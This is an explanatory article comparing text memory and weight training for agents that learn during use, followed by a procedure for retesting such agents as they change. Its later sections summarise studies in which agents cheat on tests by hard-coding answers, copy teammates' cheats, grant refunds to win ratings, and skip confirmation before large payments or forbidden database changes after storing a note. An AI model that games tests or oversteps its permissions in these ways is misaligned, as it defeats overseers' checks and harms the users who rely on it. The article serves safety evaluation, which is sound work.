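Checking can't explain all of GRPO's advantage. The GRPO agent inspected the result in seven of its 16 attempts and succeeded in the other nine without doing so. Checking also doesn't guarantee success. In one database task, the agent with transcripts and GRPO always ran a query before submitting but succeeded in only two of 16 attempts. In the attempt the study describes, the query returned a total, and the agent submitted its answer without noticing that the query handled tied dates wrongly.

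Before training, a builder could try the cheaper remedy of having the harness refuse a database answer until the agent has run at least one query. The study didn't test such a rule, though it suggests experiments that require or suppress checks. If the rule recovered most of GRPO's gain, the builder wouldn't need to change the weights.

### Four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. In each stage, the model received about 500 prepared examples rather than a stream of its own tasks. It was then tested on the current stage and on earlier and later ones.

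In the table, SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and SDFT is self-distillation with the previous stage's model as the teacher. Preference training teaches the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones. The study calls this method SDPO, but the table uses a different name because the SDPO in the transcript experiments is a different method.

| Method | New subjects | Changed facts | Gradual drift |
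| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA (rewrites the prompt) | Learned finance quickly, then lost it | Largest gain, but unchanged facts suffered | Got worse on future years |
| ACE (edits a playbook) | Similar to GEPA but slightly more stable | Similar to GEPA but smaller effects | Fitted past years, failed on future ones |
| SFT | At least one subject ended below its starting score | Learned nothing in a cleaner test | Stayed near chance |
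| SDFT | All three subjects ended at or above their starting scores | Learned nothing in a cleaner test | Improved on future years |
| Preference training | Finance and biology improved | Small gain in a cleaner test | Held up on future years |
| GRPO | At least one subject ended below its starting score | Largest gain among weight updates | Got worse on past and future years |
| Cartridges (trained cache) | Flat or worse | No overall gain | Steady at 55–58% |
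| In-place TTT (reset after each input) | Flat or worse | No clear gain | Averaged 47%, with no improvement |

GEPA's forgetting came partly from carrying one prompt through all three subjects. If the harness had saved the finance prompt and loaded it for finance questions, the biology stage couldn't have overwritten it. A builder can also save a separate adapter for each subject and load it for that subject's questions. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been a change in format.

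In the Wikipedia test, GEPA's score on changed facts reached 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, but this drop disappeared when the test excluded edits that changed only wording or format and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then neither learned the changes nor harmed other facts. GRPO and preference training reached about 0.22 on changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

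These differences are small for a test with 50 changed facts per stage. GRPO's largest gain in the original test, 6.2 points, is about three facts. The benchmark also lists the 50 validation facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, training could teach the model what kind of answer to give, but it couldn't directly teach the validation facts.

In the share-price test of gradual drift, GRPO did badly because its reward was very noisy. A prediction that was right by luck got the same reward as one based on good analysis. GEPA added general advice on reading financial reports, which lowered the profit of a simulated trading strategy. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years, but its last such test can cover only the 50 reports from 2020. At that accuracy, it would get about 31 predictions right, while random guessing would get 25 on average. A model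 that always predicted a rise would also do well in a rising market.

The last kind of change came from the agent's own actions. In a copy of Gmail, it might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email, so each step depended on the previous one. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a larger model's successful runs raised the smaller Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0%, but the fine-tuned model succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step chains. Both methods can help, but these results don't show which is better. The playbook test also had no held-out chains, so its result may partly reflect how well the notes help with familiar tasks.

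### Why the results differ

A third comparison uses corrections from people. For *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people to work with an agent on 20 paper abstracts or 20 charts each. For ten of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned their edits and comments into notes and skills. For another ten, the system trained an adapter to prefer the final version of each piece of work to the agent's first attempt. The last ten used an agent that didn't adapt.

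The researchers scored the agent's first attempt at each task against criteria drawn from that person's feedback. Notes and adapters each raised the score on abstracts by 3.7 points. On charts, notes raised it by 9.9 points and adapters by 12.1. On new tasks, notes added 2 to 3 points and adapters 5. Each group had only five people per type of work, so the small lead for adapters could be due to which people were in each group.

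| Study | Source of experience | When the agent updates | What the score covers | Length | Better method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* | The agent's own repeated attempts | After each round of attempts | The next task in the same environment | 21 to 44 tasks | Text |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Mostly prepared examples | During each stage | Earlier, current and later stages | Three to six stages of about 500 examples | Depends on the change |
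| Wang and colleagues | A person's edits and comments | After each session | The next task, then new tasks | 20 tasks per person | About equal |
| Fallah and colleagues | The agent's own attempts, once per scenario | In the background during use | Earlier and later scenarios | 100 scenarios | Weights |

How much text helps an agent depends on the experience it records. A transcript of an earlier xarray repair contains file names and commands the agent can reuse on the next bug. A set of 500 separate facts has no such reusable details, and a single prompt has to leave most of them out. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* didn't test plain transcripts or a searchable store for its first three kinds of change, so its results there show the limits of one evolving prompt or playbook. Searchable notes might do much better on changed facts.

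The timing and amount of training also differed. GRPO took eight steps after every xarray task, or 176 over the 22 bugs. In the staged experiments, each method that trained the whole model took about 16 steps per stage, or 48 over three subjects. The transcript experiments never retested an old environment during the main test. Without such a retest, GEPA would have looked very good, because it learned finance quickly and its losses came later.

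Differences between tasks explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, the rules the model had to obey were already in its context, so examples added little information. But training could still make the model more likely to follow those rules.

### What may not carry over from small models

The models in the first two studies are far less capable than the best current ones. A larger model may use its context better and write more useful notes, which would favour text. It may also be able to run a database query without training, leaving GRPO less to improve. But Hübotter and colleagues found that self-distillation works better in models that are good at using feedback, so SDPO might gain more from a larger model.

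The tests with Qwen3-8B also ran with its extended reasoning turned off. A model that reasons before answering might detect that an old transcript doesn't fit the new task, or it might follow the transcript more confidently. The comparison is therefore worth repeating on the model the product will use.

Many builders can't train that model because its developer doesn't release the weights. They have to choose between a large model with good notes and a smaller open model with notes and an adapter. None of these studies compared the two, and the large model might perform better even if training helps the small one a lot.

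### The case for text

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, argues that agents should do most of their learning in text. People can read and correct text, move it to a new model, and restore an earlier version. Keeping each user's text separate also avoids mixing users' experience in shared weights. Letta adds that written feedback contains more information than a single reward.

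The argument that weight updates are hard to reverse is strong, but it applies mainly to training a whole model. Letta says that storing a copy of a large model after every update isn't practical. An adapter is small enough to copy, so a developer can return to last week's version, though this also discards everything learned since.

A reviewer can read text and still miss its effects on the agent. Someone reviewing the successful transcripts that led the agent to skip database queries would have seen correct work and found nothing to delete.

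Text can be moved between models, but it doesn't always stay useful. In *Learning on the Job*, notes written by one model helped another. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, moving memories between environments had mixed results. Transcripts from each of the other environments helped with xarray bugs, but performance on AppWorld got worse with transcripts from any other environment.

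The ability to learn from written feedback is now a weaker reason to choose text over weight updates, because SDPO can train weights on such feedback too. Richer feedback also doesn't guarantee better results. GRPO used only rewards and still did better than SDPO in the stream of related tasks.

Letta has since conceded, in *Towards Agents That Learn* (June 2026), that current models "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks". Their notes can become too general after repeated rewriting, or stay too specific to help with new work. Letta proposes training specialised models to write better memories, with rewards when those memories improve later performance. An agent could then learn in text during use, but would depend on earlier weight training. Letta also expects developers to eventually train some memories into weights to save computation.

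### The case for new weights

The clearest advantage of trained weights is that the model doesn't have to reread the lesson for every task. In the experiment with people, agents with adapters needed 63% fewer input tokens on abstracts and 88% fewer on charts than agents with notes. Adapters also made output slightly shorter than the unadapted agent's, while notes made it 20% longer on abstracts and 6% longer on charts.

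The same experiment gives little support to another argument for updating weights, that they can store habits people find hard to put into words. Wang and colleagues sorted the criteria by subject and found that notes and adapters had captured largely the same things. On abstracts, both did well on terminology and formatting but worse on judgments such as how to frame the problem.

Text may also fail because the model lacks the ability to use it. In *WHALE*, on questions that required searching Wikipedia, harness search alone matched the best result of weight training with far fewer attempts. In maths, the same search barely helped until the model had been trained for a short time. This is good evidence that a given model needs new weights for some tasks. The maths model had only two billion weights, so a stronger one might not need the training.

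Alternating between training the weights and searching for a better harness also seems to work better than doing all the training first. In *WHALE*, alternating in short periods scored 5.3 points higher on search questions and 9.2 points higher in maths. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best combination of weights and harness by its score on the test set.

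*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines GEPA with reinforcement learning so that the prompt can hold instructions for the current task and the weights don't have to change as much. In one run, the task changed every 200 steps, from checking facts to predicting the output of code and then to physics. During the code stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%.

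The combined method also left the model better able to learn something new. When a model trained on maths with reinforcement learning was then trained on fact-checking, its score fell to almost zero within 40 steps. A model first trained with the combined method did about as well as one with no earlier training. This is a strong argument for optimising the prompt during training instead of adding a better prompt afterwards. But the method needs many tasks whose answers a program can score, which few deployed agents have.

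### A decision procedure

A builder should usually start with text, because it can help on the next task and is easy to undo. These steps then show whether to add training:

1. **Settle who may share the lesson.** Keep private information in a store for that person or company. If a private store isn't enough, use a private adapter, and train shared weights only on data whose owners have agreed to it. Even permitted sharing needs a test. When Wang and colleagues merged several people's notes, performance fell by 2.7 points on abstracts and rose by 1.1 on charts. Averaging their adapters improved both, by 1.0 and 3.1 points.

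2. **Decide how precisely someone must be able to undo it.** If a customer might ask for one fact to be removed, keep that fact in text. If returning to last week's version is enough, an adapter is also suitable. Training the whole model makes sense only if the developer can keep earlier copies and test each new one.

3. **Compare how long the lesson stays true with how long training takes.** If a setting changes every week and an update takes two days to train and test, the new weights are out of date for two days in every seven. The agent should look up such settings or keep dated notes. Training is better suited to skills that stay useful when the details change.

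4. **Check the reward.** GRPO needs a reliable score and several attempts at the same task, so it suits code with good tests. If the feedback is a person's edits, try notes first and then preference training on the first and final versions. If success depends largely on luck, as with share prices, collect better feedback before training on it.

5. **Count the tasks.** With a few dozen related tasks, text has the better evidence, although an adapter can learn from 20 sessions if a person corrects the work. With hundreds or thousands, training has more to learn from and more chances to repay its cost. Let $F$ be the daily cost of training and testing an adapter, and $c$ the cost of the context it saves on each task. The adapter pays for itself if the number of tasks per day is greater than
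$$\frac{F}{c}$$
Suppose an agent rereads 75,000 tokens of old transcripts on each of 20 model calls, at $0.30 per million tokens. This costs 45 cents per task. If training and testing cost $5 a day, the adapter saves money from the twelfth task each day, provided the agent does equally well without the transcripts.

6. **Compare four versions on new tasks.** Run the agent with neither text nor an adapter, with text alone, with the adapter alone, and with both. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, one agent solved 43.8% of familiar xarray tasks with its transcripts and adapter, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the transcripts alone. An agent trained with transcripts in its context may therefore do much worse if the builder later removes them to save money.

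For Dana's shop, notes and harness edits should be enough to handle the prices in cents, the test database and any habit of skipping the tests. Training is worth trying if the assistant still makes the same kind of mistake across hundreds of tickets, the tests catch it reliably, and the shop has agreed to let its code be used for training.

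## Keeping test results valid as the agent changes

A test before release measures an agent in its starting state. *Continual Learning Exam* writes this state as $(\theta_0, s_0)$ in its update rule, where $\theta_0$ is the released weights and $s_0$ is whatever the harness stores before anyone has used the agent. A month later, the customer is using the agent in state $(\theta_n, s_n)$, which nobody has tested.

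Two copies of one product can also become different agents. Suppose Dana's shop and a bank install the same assistant on the same day. Dana often tells hers to stop asking for permission, while the bank's staff insist on approving every change. If the harness saves these instructions, the two assistants may soon respond differently to the same request, even though they have the same weights and the same test report.

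### Harmless work, worse conduct

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether ordinary experience makes agents less safe. In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a set of software bugs for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

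Changes to weights and harnesses had similar effects. Models that trained on problems they had set themselves gradually became less safe on every test. In another experiment, after an optimizer improved an agent's workflow for coding problems, the agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless, but when it combined its three attempts into one answer, it favoured the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

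An agent's behavior can also change suddenly. In Shao and colleagues' simulation of customer service, the agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds to get good ratings. The researchers ran only ten test queries at each checkpoint, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the agent's logs support their explanation.

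Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, repeated the memory experiment with seven models and three safety tests. The agents learned only from harmless tasks, but their safety got worse in all 21 comparisons. After the web-browsing agents gained experience, the rate at which they complied with harmful requests rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers later replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rates returned to 38% and 17%. The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change, rather than the longer prompt.

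Some of the increase reflects greater ability rather than less caution. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that in some, experience had only helped the agent format its output correctly. These made up 0% to 17% of the browser cases and 18% to 39% of the simulated household cases, depending on the model. Evaluators should therefore record whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or succeeded.

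The problem also occurs in more recent models. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small clean-up jobs, such as deleting a TODO file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent wrote a note. In a new session with the note loaded, the agent was then given a high-stakes task, such as sending $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about 80% of these tasks with a note and less than 1% without one. For Fable 5, a stronger model, the note raised the rate from about 1% to 5%.

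Many of the notes had turned permission for one job into a general rule. But notes that reviewers judged to be fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones, so reading the notes can't replace testing the agent. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that the original permission didn't cover, and the harness always loaded the note, so their rates don't measure how often this happens in deployment. Five of their six models also come from Anthropic.

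### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a record of their work can learn bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer. Correct code therefore failed, and agents could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve.

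When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' earlier code, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid's instructions to single agents included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated with no example to copy.

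Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In another experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the cheat from the record would work better.

The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is stronger when the agent keeps its conversation than when only its notes are passed on. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty team record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points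 or more, so this 7-point gap may be a small real effect or chance.

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Notes had a much larger effect in experiments by Liang and colleagues. Their agents made ten legitimate repairs to outdated tests and wrote notes on how to make such repairs. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of a set of impossible coding tasks, up from 29%. The effect may have been larger because these notes recorded a general procedure, such as updating a test when it disagrees with the code, while the notes in Vaid's experiment came from a single problem.

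Most of Vaid's agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Evaluators should test agents with the shared record they will use, because a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

### Experience that makes an agent safer

Completing ordinary tasks first can also make an agent safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. The share handled safely was 9 to 52 percentage points higher after 20 tasks than at the start. The smallest Llama model went from 6% to 58%.

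This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but the agents in the two studies carried forward different things. Sun and colleagues left a full conversation in the context and found that the users' ordinary requests mattered more than the agent's replies. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the stored experience was mostly advice on how to complete tasks. The studies also used different models and tests, so it's unclear which difference matters most. A fresh agent's safety score can therefore be too high or too low for the same agent later, and only a retest will show which.

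### A procedure for retesting

1. Record the version of the model and any adapter, the harness with its prompts and skills, the tools and their permissions, and the memory store. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed since the last test.
2. Save a snapshot of all these parts at the same moment, including any record the agent shares with others. If the provider hosts the model, save its exact identifier and find out when the provider will withdraw it.
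3. Decide in advance which events will trigger a retest.
4. Run the old tasks and the safety tests on a copy of the snapshot, and run them again on the stateless baseline.
5. If conduct has worsened, remove one kind of persistent state at a time to find the cause.
6. Repair the fault or roll back to an earlier snapshot.
7. Rerun the tests that failed and the old tasks, then repeat them after the agent has been in use for a while.

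The fourth step needs both kinds of test because evidence that an agent has become more capable does not show that it is safe, as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, show how to carry out that step. They built up the memories of simulated office assistants and stopped every 200 interactions to run the same 40 harmless requests with the memory read-only. They attributed a violation, such as giving one patient another patient's details, to memory only if the same agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the agent's memory.

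By this measure, violations generally increased as memory grew. Memory systems that searched widely through old records reached rates of 30% to 50% in two simulated workplaces, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. Shuffling past interactions mostly preserved the trend, so what an agent has stored seems to matter more than the order it arrived in.

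On one Enron employee's real emails, even an agent with no memory accumulated violations, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Someone watching only the live agent could have blamed its memory when the cause was the change in the emails.

An agent should be retested after any new model, adapter, harness edit or tool permission. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) adds wiping a memory store and moving it to a new system, two events that most memory benchmarks leave out. Offline review should also trigger a retest, since it can rewrite many notes at once. Because notes also accumulate gradually, retests should run after a set number of additions, such as every 200 new notes. The refund case shows that one incident can matter more than months of routine work, so complaints, unusual rewards and near misses should trigger a retest too.

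Some evaluators already test agents with accumulated memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, compares how agents behave with and without a memory of highly rated past interactions. *PersistBench*, part of the UK government's Inspect Evals collection, tests whether stored memories leak into unrelated requests or make a model flatter the user. It generates three answers to each request and scores the worst, which suits failures that matter even when rare. Letta tests agents with memory that its staff's agents built up in real use, which is more realistic than memory written for the test.

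### How many tests it takes

Suppose Dana's assistant solved 60% of test tickets at release and solves 75% two months later. Dana has forbidden it to run migrations on the live database. At release, it broke this rule 1% of the time in situations designed to tempt it, and it now does so 4% of the time. This change is slightly smaller than the one Liang and colleagues found for Fable 5.

The evaluator doesn't know these true rates and has to estimate them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tests for each version is about

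$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

| Change | Tests for each version |
| --- | --- |
| Success rises from 60% to 75% | 150 |
| Forbidden action rises from 1% to 11% | 85 |
| Forbidden action rises from 1% to 4% | 420 |
| Forbidden action rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

With 150 tests of each kind, the evaluator would probably detect the improvement but miss the rise in forbidden migrations. With 500 of each, the assistant would typically run about 5 forbidden migrations at release and 20 after two months, a large enough difference to detect even with the stricter exact tests that suit rare events. Vaid chose sample sizes by simulation before each experiment, and most groups had 84 agents. That was enough to detect the very large effects in those experiments, but it would usually be too few to detect a rise from 1% to 4%.

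Even if the assistant runs no forbidden migrations in $n$ tests, its true rate of running them could be as high as about $3/n$, or 2% after 150 tests.

The tests should use many different situations. Suppose the evaluator runs 50 situations ten times each, and results from the same situation have a correlation of 0.2. The 500 runs then contain about as much information as

$$\frac{500}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.2} \approx 179$$

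independent runs. Using the same situations for both versions recovers some of the loss, because a difficult situation affects both scores. The same problem applies to memories. Liang and colleagues warn that 600 test runs using six sets of notes are not 600 independent samples of what an agent might write. As with private adapters, a claim about the whole product also needs snapshots from many customers.

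### Finding the cause

The evaluator now makes several copies of the two-month snapshot and removes something different from each. The results might look like this:

| Version of the assistant | Tickets solved | Forbidden migrations in 500 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At release | 60% | 5 |
| After two months | 75% | 20 |
| Notes removed | 66% | 6 |
| New skills removed | 69% | 19 |
| Tool record removed | 74% | 21 |

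The notes are the likely cause, but deleting them all would also undo much of the improvement. The evaluator can remove half of them, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. With 64 notes, this takes six rounds. Suppose the search ends at the note "Dana doesn't want to be asked about database changes." Removing only that note leaves the assistant solving 74% of tickets, with six forbidden migrations in 500 tests.

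*MemEvoBench* (2026) used a simple version of this method. When its evaluators removed an agent's evolved memory, unsafe behaviour fell substantially.

Removing one thing at a time can miss a fault with two independent causes. If a note and a skill each lead the assistant to run migrations, it will still run them after either one is removed. In that case, the evaluator should start from the release version and add the notes, skills and tool record separately. Finding a fault that appears only when two of them are present requires testing pairs.

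### Rolling back

Restoring an old snapshot discards later lessons and can also bring back what people deliberately removed, such as a permission Dana has withdrawn or personal data a customer has asked the shop to delete. Whoever restores the snapshot needs a list of these removals and must apply them again. A rollback also doesn't undo the assistant's past actions. If it has already run a forbidden migration, somebody has to repair the database separately.

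*Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a note may leave copies of its information in the agent's summaries, caches and embeddings (the lists of numbers that a search system uses to compare texts). It proposes measuring separately how much each of these still reveals after a deletion.

Corrections can fail in a similar way. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for their former surname. The right answer was Johnson, but the memory system had stored "20" and then saved several repetitions of it. The top five search results all contained the mistake and not the correction, even 30 sessions later. The evaluator therefore has to ask the question again to confirm that a fault is gone, rather than just check that the corrected record exists.

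Researchers have paid little attention to these problems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents with persistent state and records which operations each one covers. Retrieving stored information appears in 269 and writing it in 200, but forgetting appears in only 66. Just 27 include any way to roll back decisions that stored information has affected, and none of the 435 reports how often recovery worked or what resources it required. The counts are estimates, since coders can disagree about what a work covers. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on deletion and rollback, so their sample probably doesn't understate how common such work is. Deletion and rollback would also help against deliberate tampering, because false information planted in a memory store can affect an agent long after that session has ended.

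Text is still much easier to repair than weights. The Qwen3-Coder agent that began writing harmful code had unchanged weights, so deleting its saved strategies would return it to its starting state. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references instead raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Shao and colleagues tried extra safety training on one of the models that had trained itself, but its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

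Memory can also be used to correct an agent's behavior. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store examples of refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests. A better-designed memory may avoid this. In *Membrane* (2026), adding a safety memory to a system that screens requests cut mistaken refusals by more than 40% on two sets of harmless prompts, while the share of harmful requests it blocked stayed at almost 90%. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training agents on their own failures reduced compliance with fraud requests from 75% to 14%.

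The best fix for Dana's assistant may be to replace the faulty note with a more exact one: "On 3 March, Dana approved deleting a scratch table without asking. Always ask before changing the live database." The evaluator should then rerun the 500 migration tests, because even a narrow note can affect work it wasn't meant to cover.
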